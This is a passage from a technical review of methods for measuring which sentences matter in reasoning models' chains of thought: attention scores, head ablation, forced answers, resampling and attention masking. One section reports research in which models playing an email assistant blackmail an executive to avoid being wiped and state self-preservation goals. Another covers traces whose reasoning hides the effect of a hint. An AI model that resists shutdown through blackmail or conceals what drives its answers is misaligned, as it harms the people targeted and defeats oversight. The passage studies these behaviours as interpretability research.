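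Hartman and colleagues conclude from the increases that the small model inherits the reasoning model's thought anchors. But the rank correlation on MATH was already 0.70 before the small model trained on these traces, and training added only 0.08, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on learning from them. Some of it may come from position, since both models read the same sentences in the same order. Sentences that state plans or doubts may also attract attention in almost any language model. Those sentences could still be important, but the scores would then be weaker evidence about how reasoning models in particular work.

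Receiver heads are more common in late layers in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B shows no such trend. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), a blog post, compares the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model trained to follow instructions, on 100 rollouts of grade-school arithmetic. The receiver heads were mostly in late layers in Qwen and early layers in Gemma. The post defines receiver heads as the top 1 percent in each model, so its counts, 12 of 1,152 heads in Qwen and 3 of 272 in Gemma, cannot show whether such heads are more common in one model than the other. It also warns that the traces were not matched for length. Both models with late receiver heads are Qwen models, so the late position might be a feature of that family and have little to do with reasoning.

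### Removing receiver heads

To test whether receiver heads contribute to reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues ablated (disabled) them and checked how well the model did without them. They used 32 MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and ran the model 16 times on each. They counted a run as wrong if it had produced no answer after 16,384 tokens.

For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer. Without this matching, a difference might only show that late layers matter more than early ones, since this model's receiver heads are more common there. The accuracies, with 95 percent confidence intervals, were as follows:

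| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) |
| 128 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 | 48.8% (39.3 to 58.3) | 52.7% (43.0 to 62.5) |
| 512 | 27.7% (17.2 to 38.2) | 37.3% (27.5 to 47.1) |

With 512 of the 1,920 heads removed, the difference between receiver heads and controls is 9.6 points and statistically significant (p = .02). Excluding the unfinished runs leaves the difference about the same (29 percent versus 39 percent). With 256 heads removed, the difference is only 3.9 points and the intervals largely overlap.

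Removing 512 control heads already lowers performance by about 27 points, so most of the damage comes from losing more than a quarter of the model's heads, regardless of which ones. The controls were also imperfect at this level. In some late layers, more than half of the heads counted as receiver heads, leaving too few others to remove as controls. The researchers used the heads with the lowest kurtosis in those layers, so some heads belonged to both groups.

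A more serious limitation is that the ablation and the score involve very different numbers of heads. The score averages 16 to 64 heads, but the significant difference appeared only when 512 were removed. Removing 128 heads, at least twice as many as any version of the score uses, had no significant effect. The experiment therefore supports the claim that heads with high kurtosis matter somewhat more than others as a large group, but it doesn't show that the few heads used in the score matter. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing heads, which may be why the difference appeared only after so many were removed.

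Selecting heads by their effects can produce a much larger drop. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selects heads by activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another, as causal tracing does. Setting the selected heads' outputs to zero reduced accuracy from 65.63 percent to 0, while removing a comparison set reduced it to 37.50 percent. The selected heads also mattered when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, so they weren't specific to reasoning traces. The comparison with Bogdan and colleagues is loose, because the experiments differ in more than how they select heads. But kurtosis describes only the shape of a head's attention, so it probably identifies the most important heads less well than measuring their effects directly. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) likewise argues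 that finding the heads critical to reasoning requires observing how the model's reasoning changes when each head has less stored information to read.

The result can also depend on what replaces a head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a pilot test that replaced the outputs of five heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with their averages. Performance on competition mathematics fell from about 60 to about 50, whether the five heads came from a set linked to reasoning or from a set found in the base model. A drop in accuracy after ablation is therefore weak evidence about a particular group of heads unless ablating a comparable group causes a smaller drop.

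### Important heads and important sentences

Even if receiver heads turned out to be essential, that wouldn't show that the sentences they attend to most are important, because ablation removes everything a head does. A receiver head also attends to the question, the neighboring sentences and the many sentences with low scores, and its contribution could come from any of these.

For example, a head might correctly copy digits from one line of a calculation to the next, but use the full stop of an early planning sentence as an attention sink when there is no digit to copy. The head would have high kurtosis, and the planning sentence would have a high score. Removing the head would damage the arithmetic, but the planning sentence would not contribute to that damage.

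A more direct test would keep the heads but block only their attention to their highest-scoring sentences, then do the same for low-scoring sentences at similar positions. If blocking attention to the high-scoring sentences changed later text much more, that attention must affect what the model writes. The existing comparisons with causal measures are less direct and find only weak correlations of about 0.2.

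*ATTNPO* (2026) comes closer to testing the attended steps themselves, though with different heads. It uses traces whose steps are labeled essential or redundant to find heads that give essential steps more attention while the model writes its final solution. The best head ranked an essential step above a redundant one in 95 percent of pairs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers then took correct traces on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, deleted either the top or the bottom 30 percent of steps by that head's score, and had the model answer. Deleting high-scoring steps reduced the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, while deleting low-scoring steps had little effect.

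This is better evidence than ablation that attention can identify steps the model needs. But the experimenters chose the head because it separated essential from redundant steps, whereas selecting heads by kurtosis uses no such labels. The result shows that some heads' attention helps identify important steps, but not whether the heads with the highest kurtosis are among them. Combining several heads also brought only limited gains, so averaging 16 or 64 may not be the best way to use them.

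*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares receiver heads with heads chosen because they attend far back in the text. The two sets' token scores were strongly correlated, which the paper treats as mutual corroboration. The correlation does show that the scores don't depend much on using kurtosis to select heads. However, both sets measure attention, so position and attention sinks could affect both in the same way. The paper's more relevant observation is that changing a highly attended token typically shifted the course of the reasoning, while changing a less attended one more often altered only the local phrasing.

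One informal experiment removed 20 receiver heads and remeasured counterfactual importance, which is how much the final answers change when a sentence is replaced with one of different meaning and the model regenerates the rest. The importance of planning sentences roughly doubled, although it should have fallen if receiver heads carry those sentences' influence. The importance of computation sentences fell, while removing 20 random heads lowered the importance of nearly every sentence type. But the experiment used a single problem and only 12 rollouts, so one different answer changes an estimated probability by 8 percentage points, and the result could easily be noise.

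### The score as a working label

Hartman and colleagues use the receiver-head score, without resampling, to decide which sentences count as thought anchors. They aim to protect a model from distillation, in which someone trains a smaller "student" model on its published traces. Their method, Thought Anchor Removals, deletes 5 to 30 sentences from each finished trace in the hope that the student will learn less from what remains.

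The method worked in only some settings. Hartman and colleagues report that, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, removing the targeted sentences hurt the student's performance substantially more than removing random ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the deletions did not reduce student accuracy. On MATH, they made no meaningful difference to the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy was already very low.

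The method removes uncertainty management first, then planning, then self-checking, and uses the score only to order sentences within each type. The comparison with random removal therefore does not by itself validate the score, since deleting sentences that contain "wait" might have done as well. The experiment also measures what a student learns from an edited text, not what influenced the model that wrote it. The deletions came after the teacher had finished, so they could not change its answers.

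The details of the label also vary. Hartman and colleagues use 24, 28 or 32 receiver heads for the same teacher model in different parts of the paper. In one analysis, they treat the ten highest-scoring sentences of each trace as its thought anchors, and active computation is the most common type among them. This need not contradict Bogdan and colleagues' finding that computation gets little attention, because a common type can supply many of the top ten sentences even if its average score is low. The result may also reflect how Hartman and colleagues assign types, since they match keywords and count every unmatched sentence as active computation. Testing the score itself would require deleting high-scoring and low-scoring sentences of the same type and comparing the results.

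## Measuring a sentence's effect by resampling the rest of the trace

Attention scores describe how a model processed an existing trace. A more direct way to measure a sentence's effect is to have the model answer many times with the sentence and many times without it, then compare the answers. The result depends heavily on whether the model has to answer at once or may first write out the rest of its reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues tried both procedures on the same traces. Calculations ranked highest when the model had to answer at once, and plans and expressions of doubt ranked highest when it could finish reasoning first.

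### Forcing an answer after each sentence

To force an answer, Bogdan and colleagues stop the model after a sentence, append "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, and let the model fill in the box. They do this 100 times after every sentence, which gives a distribution of answers at each point in the trace. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions just before and just after it:

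forced-answer importance of Sᵢ = KL(answers forced before Sᵢ, answers forced after Sᵢ)

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) traces this kind of early answering to Lanham and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to measure how much a model's stated reasoning matters. The method takes fairly little compute because each sample needs only the few tokens of an answer.

The method works well for steps that lead directly to an answer, but badly for a step like sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, which proposes converting the number to decimal. If the model has to answer right after that sentence, the only result in the text so far is 20 bits, which is wrong. The model doesn't finish carrying out the plan and reach 19 bits until sentence 41. The forced answers therefore change at the sentences where the model does the calculation, and the method gives the plan little or no credit.

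Bogdan and colleagues describe the problem more generally. Suppose a correct answer requires a certain sentence, and the model reliably writes that sentence late in the trace. Answers forced before that sentence will then be mostly wrong, so they can't show which earlier sentences led the model to the correct answer. Forced-answer importance therefore measures how much a sentence helps the model answer immediately.

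### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find the point where a model settles on its answer. They tested three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it) on two sets of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, as well as on logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model give its most likely answer, with no random sampling. The step confidence pᵢ is the probability of the first token of the answer after i sentences. The commitment boundary, i*, is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

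i* = the value of i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The boundary is defined as the largest increase in a trace, so every trace has one, and the important measure is how far that increase exceeds the others. In 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

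After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its values with no trace and with the full trace. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. A reader couldn't easily pick them out, because sentences that open with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

The researchers also corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by adding or subtracting up to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only the numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer:

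| Numbers corrupted | Text up to the boundary, corrupted | Whole trace, corrupted after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased toward the conclusion that later steps don't matter. When the researchers corrupt numbers after the boundary, the model can still read the correct earlier working, but when they corrupt numbers before it, they also remove the later text, where the model might have caught the error. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers and leave the later text in place. Even in this set-up, corrupting half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28 percent of runs, which is hard to explain if the later steps have no influence.

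The results also depend on which traces are included. Scalena and colleagues left out problems the model could solve without a trace, and traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every trace they kept therefore raised confidence by at least 0.5, though not necessarily in a single sentence. They also dropped traces where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 both begin with 4 for one of the models. This removed about 9 percent of traces overall but more than half of gemma's traces on AIME.

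They caution that the appended words push the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. In the base-16 trace, the text has reached 19 bits by sentence 41, and a forced answer there would probably be 19. But when the model continues, it returns to 20 in sentences 42, 64 and 68, and its rollouts don't all end in the correct answer until after sentence 73. A sentence in that stretch could therefore affect the model's final answer without changing the forced one.

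Resampling also gives a less abrupt picture. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, about a third of the ambiguous points in traces still had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight attempts to continue from them. The paper treats this as evidence against theories in which a trace crosses once from failing to succeeding, or steadily gets worse. This is compatible with the commitment boundary, because a model can clearly favor one answer if it must answer now and still be quite likely to reach a different one if it continues.

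### Resampling and counterfactual importance

To credit early steps with their later consequences, Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish. For sentence Sᵢ, they keep everything before it and generate 100 rollouts in which the model writes a new sentence, Tᵢ, and then the rest of the trace. They also generate 100 rollouts that keep Sᵢ and rewrite only what follows. Resampling importance compares the final answers:

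resampling importance of Sᵢ = KL(answers without Sᵢ, answers with Sᵢ)

The rollouts that keep one sentence also serve as the rollouts without the next, so a trace needs about 100 rollouts per sentence. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts, most of them hundreds or thousands of tokens long. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* describes this as too much compute to use at scale and instead trains probes, small classifiers that predict which sentences are important from a model's internal activity.

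Resampling importance is a flawed measure because the new sentence often means the same as the old one. For example, one replacement for sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which is practically the same plan. A rollout that starts this way shows little about what would have happened without the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore use a sentence-embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. They count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median over all pairs of an original sentence and its replacement. Counterfactual importance uses only the rollouts that pass this filter:

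counterfactual importance of Sᵢ = KL(answers without Sᵢ where Tᵢ differs in meaning, answers with Sᵢ)

Suppose that with sentence 13 in place the model answers 19 in 90 percent of rollouts and 20 in the other 10 percent. Of the 100 rollouts without it, suppose 60 begin with the same plan in other words and also reach 19 in 90 percent of cases. The other 40 begin with something else and split evenly between 19 and 20. Taking all 100 together, the model answers 19 in 74 percent of them, which gives:

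resampling importance = 0.74 × ln(0.74/0.9) + 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.1) ≈ 0.10

Counterfactual importance uses only the 40 rollouts that begin differently and comes to 0.51, as in the earlier example of KL divergence. Both figures are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The first figure misses most of the effect because it includes paraphrases. Bogdan and colleagues write that the unfiltered measure may overestimate sentences whose replacements are usually similar. But if a paraphrase has the same effect as the original, including paraphrases can only lower the divergence, as it does here.

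The replacements for sentence 13 help explain why it has the highest counterfactual importance in its trace. One replacement began converting the number digit by digit, wrote the first 6 as 0110, and ended in a wrong answer. Converting to decimal, as sentence 13 proposes, avoids this error because the leading zero never appears. Sentence 12 had already proposed converting the number or checking for leading zeros, but the share of correct rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply only at 13. The decisive step was therefore the choice of decimal.

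### How much of a score is sampling error

The filter makes the comparison cleaner but discards rollouts. In the example, the success rate differs by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. If n usable rollouts remain without the sentence and 100 with it, the standard error of that difference is:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.9 × 0.1/100)

| Usable rollouts without the sentence | Standard error | Approximate 95% range around 0.40 | Average KL if the sentence had no effect |
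|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.29 to 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.06 |

With ten usable replacements, it is hard to tell a small effect from a very large one. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

The last column shows that the estimates are also biased upward. KL divergence can't be negative, so random errors don't cancel out. If a sentence has no effect and there are two possible answers, the estimated divergence still averages roughly ½ × (1/n + 1/100). A sentence that the model nearly always repeats has few usable replacements, so its score tends to be too high as well as uncertain. Averaging over many sentences reduces the uncertainty but not the bias.

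### Plans and calculations

Active computation has the highest average importance of the common sentence types when importance is measured by forcing answers. Plan generation and uncertainty management rank above both active computation and fact retrieval when the measure is counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues found the same ordering for counterfactual importance in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

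Their explanation is that earlier sentences often settle which calculations the model will do. Once the trace includes a plan to convert 66666 to decimal, the model will almost certainly multiply 6 by 65,536 at some point. If one rollout doesn't start with that multiplication, the model can do it a sentence later. Replacing the sentence that contains the multiplication therefore changes little, even though the multiplication is necessary for the answer.

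Sampling error is unlikely to have produced this contrast. Replacements for computation sentences differed from the original less often than replacements for plans and doubts, so computation scores should have had the larger upward bias, but they were still lower.

The similarity filter is a more serious concern. An embedding model would probably treat "393216+24576=417,792" and the same line with one wrong digit as nearly identical, so the filter would discard the rollout with the error, even though the error could easily change the final answer. For a calculation, counterfactual importance therefore mostly measures the effect of doing something else at that point and largely misses the effect of calculating incorrectly.

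Position may also contribute, because a late sentence has less text left to influence. Problem-setup sentences come about a tenth of the way through a trace and have fairly high counterfactual importance, while sentences that state the final answer come near the end and have the lowest. Self-checking sentences also tend to come late and have low counterfactual importance, despite their high receiver-head scores.

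A high score also doesn't mean that a sentence was irreplaceable. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* tested whether continuing from any point in a trace works better than starting the problem again with the same total number of tokens. It found such a point in only 1 of 178 cases. A plan can raise the success rate well above that of the alternatives at the same position, even if several fresh attempts would have found an equally good plan.

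### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues calculate how much more often a later sentence, F, appears when Sᵢ is present:

importance of Sᵢ for F = P(F appears, given Sᵢ) − P(F appears, given a Tᵢ that differs in meaning)

F rarely reappears word for word, so the sentence closest to F in each rollout counts as F if their similarity is at least 0.8. The score is positive if Sᵢ makes F more likely and negative if it makes F less likely.

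In one problem, the model must find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. In sentence 12 of the trace, the model plans to count the 4s in the units place, and sentence 16 is "Starting with the 4's." The plan raises the probability of sentence 16 by 0.39. In the same trace, a sentence where the model adds up all the 4s lowers the probability of it later rechecking the hundreds place by 0.22.

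These scores are total effects, so they include any influence that passes through the sentences in between. The paper's formula uses only replacements that differ in meaning, but its pseudocode counts every rollout in which the model rewrote the sentence. If the published scores follow the pseudocode, paraphrases have probably weakened them, as in the example of sentence 13.

### When a removed idea comes back

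The filter checks only the sentence that directly replaces the original. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues point out that the model may write the same idea again later. They studied this with a scenario from Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads that Kyle, the new technology chief, plans to wipe it at five o'clock and that Kyle is having an affair.

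Macar and colleagues used four open-weight reasoning models, including one with 32 billion parameters and the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each model and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Suppose the researchers remove a sentence containing a plan to threaten Kyle, and the model writes much the same plan four sentences later. The outcome doesn't change, so the removed sentence gets a low score even if the plan is essential. In the blackmail traces, ordinary counterfactual importance was about equally high for every type of sentence, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

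Resilience measures how hard it is to remove an idea from a trace. The procedure regenerates the trace from the original sentence onward. If the closest match in the new text is similar enough to the original, it regenerates again from that match. It stops when no close match appears or when it reaches a preset limit. For example, suppose an idea removed at sentence 10 comes back at sentence 14, comes back at sentence 15 after a second regeneration, and is absent after a third. It came back twice, so its resilience is 2.

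Macar and colleagues then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where the idea never comes back:

counterfactual++ importance of Sᵢ = KL(answers where no sentence from position i onward resembles Sᵢ, answers with Sᵢ)

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points when two outcomes are split about evenly. Plans took more rounds to remove and had a larger effect once removed. The researchers suggest that the self-preservation statements are more rationalizations than causes of the blackmail.

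The result for plans follows partly from how the measure is defined. A rollout with nothing like a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end with a threat to Kyle, so selecting such rollouts also selects for other outcomes, which differs from removing the plan and leaving everything else to chance. The near-zero score for self-preservation statements is more convincing because this selection would, if anything, exaggerate their effect. Rollouts without these statements may also be the ones where the model is less inclined to resist.

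But self-preservation could still influence the model even if a sentence about survival has little effect. The prompt already instructs the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails announce the wipe. Both remain when a sentence is removed. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a part in the model's behavior.

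### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

Earlier studies often edited traces by hand. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write that text at that point. An on-policy intervention uses text that the model produces there. For example, to insert a doubt, they sample many possible next sentences and choose one that expresses doubt.

Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy interventions by inserting doubts, pauses, questions, ethical concerns, warnings about consequences and suggestions of alternatives. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences changed the final outcome little, while on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects and eliminated the behavior for some targets. They attribute the difference to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites text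 that doesn't fit.

They also classified what happened in the 128 characters after each insertion, compared with the 128 before it. The model could ignore the sentence, acknowledge it without changing course, or change its plan:

| Inserted sentence | Ignored: blackmail | Ignored: whistleblowing | Ignored: MATH | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Plan changed: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
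| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| From the same model in another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled on-policy | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the plan more often than handwritten ones, but by less than 3 points. On MATH, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often, and the model ignored almost a third of the on-policy ones, though on-policy sentences scored higher on a separate 0-to-5 rating of local effect (3.84 against 3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics may depend less on context. Their objection to handwritten edits is therefore weakest for mathematics, the source of most evidence on sentence attribution.

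### Influences the trace doesn't mention

Resampling can also measure the effect of something that never appears in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of that answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the trace at every possible point, copied the part before each cut into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

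The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied portion got longer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it. Across the whole set of traces, "Wait" also appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, because the hint slightly shifts many choices along the way. For traces like these, a list of the few most important sentences would mislead, since the influence is spread over the whole text. The finding covers only questions where the hint worked, and the researchers chose the traces by hand.

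Macar and colleagues used a design that needed less computation to study résumé screening. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, given the same résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces but only one rollout from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" answers within each cluster. Averaging over many similar sentences can give a fairly precise estimate of their average effect, even though a single rollout provides almost no information about one sentence.

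For one résumé, a sentence noting that the question was whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" answers by 7.5 percentage points. For another, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" in 99 percent of cases but had a minuscule effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Ranking sentences only by their association with an answer would have placed it near the top.

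The sentences that differed most in frequency between Black female and White male candidates also tended to have effects in the direction of the known bias, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.25). Across eight résumés, a separate statistical analysis that didn't use resampling attributed an average of 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions to which sentences appeared. The result was statistically significant for five of the résumés.

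### From many continuations back to one trace

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect over the continuations that a model might write. It doesn't show whether a particular trace would have reached a different answer without the sentence. Suppose again that the model answers 19 in 90 of 100 rollouts with sentence 13 and in 50 of 100 when something else replaces it, and that the observed trace ends in 19. That trace might still have ended in 19 without sentence 13, since half of the rollouts with a replacement did.

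The chance that this particular trace needed sentence 13 is somewhere between 44 and 56 percent. If every run that succeeds without the sentence would also succeed with it, the sentence makes the difference in 40 of the 90 successful runs, or 44 percent. If instead the 10 runs that fail with the sentence would all have succeeded without it, only 40 of the 90 would have succeeded anyway, and the sentence makes the difference in the other 50, or 56 percent. More rollouts would make the two success rates more precise, but they wouldn't show whether this trace would have succeeded without the sentence.

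Resampling also does not directly show how the model computed anything in that trace. A sentence with a large total effect may have a large direct effect on later steps or none at all. To find out which, a researcher has to keep the text of the trace fixed and change which parts of it later tokens can attend to.

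## Blocking later steps from attending to a sentence

Attention suppression stops every later token from attending to one sentence of a finished trace, then measures how much the model's predictions for the later text change. The trace's text stays fixed throughout. Bogdan and colleagues used this method mainly in their case study of the base-16 trace, to find which earlier sentences each later sentence depends on.

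### From one mask to a matrix of effects

The researcher first runs the model over the whole trace and saves its next-token distribution at each position. The researcher then runs it on the same text with one sentence masked, for example sentence 32, so that no later token can attend to it in any head of any layer. The KL divergence between the two distributions at a later position shows how much the prediction there depended on sentence 32.

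The mask works on the scores that a head computes before the softmax. It replaces the scores for the blocked positions with −∞, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. As *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes, the softmax then redistributes the blocked attention to other positions. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give the rule for a single layer:

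new weight = old weight / (1 − total weight on the blocked positions)

If a head puts 0.5 of its attention on a sentence and 0.3 and 0.2 on two other positions, blocking that sentence raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Blocking also changes the vectors in higher layers, so the weights there can shift in other ways.

To get from tokens to sentences, Bogdan and colleagues take the logarithm of each KL divergence and average over the later sentence:

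effect of sentence i on sentence j = average over tokens t in j of ln KL(pₜ, pₜ with i masked)

Masking each sentence in turn fills a matrix with one entry for every pair of an earlier and a later sentence. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, the masked runs process about 300,000 tokens in all, roughly a hundredth of what resampling requires. The model can also process the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

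In the base-16 trace, one set of peaks in the matrix links sentence 12, which expresses doubt about the answer of 20 bits, to sentence 43, which gives the conflicting answer of 19. Sentence 43 affects sentence 65, a question about why the answers differ, and sentence 12 affects sentence 66, a suggestion that leading zeros don't count. Other peaks link the result 419,430 in sentence 32 to the decision in sentence 46 to recheck it and the confirmation in sentence 59. Bogdan and colleagues interpret this as a structure of proposals, discrepancies and checks. This reading is plausible but based on one trace.

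### Attention knockout

Attention suppression is a form of attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models recall facts. For example, a model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Geva and colleagues blocked the last position, where the model predicts the answer, from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words. They did this in all heads over a few neighboring layers at a time (9 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J).

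Geva and colleagues tested about 1,200 queries per model, all of which the model answered correctly without the mask. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They concluded that the last position receives information about the relation ("is owned by") first, then about the subject.

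An attention knockout shows whether a prediction depended on the information that heads took from the blocked words, which attention weights alone don't show. It also measures the combined effect when several heads attend to the same words and partly cancel each other. A small effect is harder to interpret, because later components may compensate for the blocked attention.

Bogdan and colleagues' mask is much wider than that of Geva and colleagues, who blocked one position in a few layers to find the layers where information moves. A narrow mask leaves other routes open, since a head in another layer can attend to the blocked words, or another token can attend to them and pass the information on. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocked attention in several layers at once to avoid such leaks. Bogdan and colleagues block every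 later token from attending to the sentence in every layer, which closes all these routes because only attention can move information between positions (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

### Direct effects and the sentences in between

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, applied a version of the method to a model's reasoning about invented criminal cases. They describe the result as the direct causal effect of each sentence on every later one. This is correct only if holding the words in between fixed is enough to rule out indirect effects, since influence can still pass through the model's internal vectors for those words.

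For example, in the base-16 trace, sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal, sentence 14 is "Let's try that approach to cross-verify", and sentence 15 begins the conversion. When the model processes "that approach", its attention heads can bring in information from sentence 13, so the vectors at those two words may represent a decimal conversion even though the words don't mention one. Masking sentence 13 for all later tokens makes the model recompute those vectors without that information. The predictions in sentence 15 can therefore change because the model can't attend to sentence 13 directly, or because the vectors in sentence 14 no longer represent the plan.

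A path-specific mask blocks only the attention from sentence 15 to sentence 13 and leaves sentence 14's vectors unchanged. Suppose the model gives "convert" a probability of 0.90 in sentence 15 with no mask, 0.85 with the path-specific mask and 0.50 with the full mask. Blocking the direct attention to sentence 13 lowers the probability by only 0.05. The further drop of 0.35 under the full mask comes from changes to sentence 14's vectors.

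| Intervention on sentence 13 | What stays fixed | What the change in sentence 15 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it and regenerate the rest | Only the text before sentence 13 | The total effect |
| Block all later tokens from attending to it | The words of sentence 14 | Direct reading, plus influence through sentence 14's vectors |
| Block only sentence 15 from attending to it | The words and vectors of sentence 14 | Direct reading alone |
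| Block only sentence 14 from attending to it | Sentence 15's access to sentence 13 | Influence through sentence 14's vectors alone |

The last two effects need not add up to the second, because either route may be enough by itself. A path-specific mask also has to cover the last token of sentence 14, because the model predicts the first token of sentence 15 there.

*CASE* (2026) uses a path-specific mask of this kind in its method for making a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. The mask blocks the answer from attending to the instruction but keeps the vectors of the reasoning in between. The paper notes that this removes only the direct path, because those vectors may already encode the instruction.

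Path-specific masks suit researchers who want to draw arrows between sentences, because with the full mask, an arrow from sentence 13 to sentence 15 may only reflect influence that passes through sentence 14. JeaniceK and colleagues joined strong links into chains of reasoning, and the chain they print reads fairly coherently, but their method can't distinguish direct influence from influence through an intermediate sentence. Path-specific masking need not take more compute. If researchers save the vectors from the first run, they need to recompute only the later sentence in each pair, which again comes to about 300,000 tokens in total.

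### When the text repeats a result

Attention suppression can give an essential sentence almost no credit if the trace repeats its content. Take an invented trace of four sentences:

1. Adding these gives 419,430.
2. Next I need the number of bits.
3. The number is 419,430.
4. Since 419,430 is below 524,288, it needs 19 bits.

Suppose we treat 419,430 as a single token and group all other possible tokens together. Suppose also that the model gives 419,430 a probability of 0.95 in sentence 4 when it can read everything.

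| Masked sentences | Probability of 419,430 in sentence 4 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.05 | 2.65 |

When sentence 1 is masked, the model copies the number from sentence 3, and vice versa. The matrix would therefore show almost no effect from either sentence on the number in sentence 4, although the model needs one of them to produce it. Masking sentence 1 does have a large effect on sentence 3, because the model then has no source for the number there, but the arrows don't continue from sentence 3 to sentence 4.

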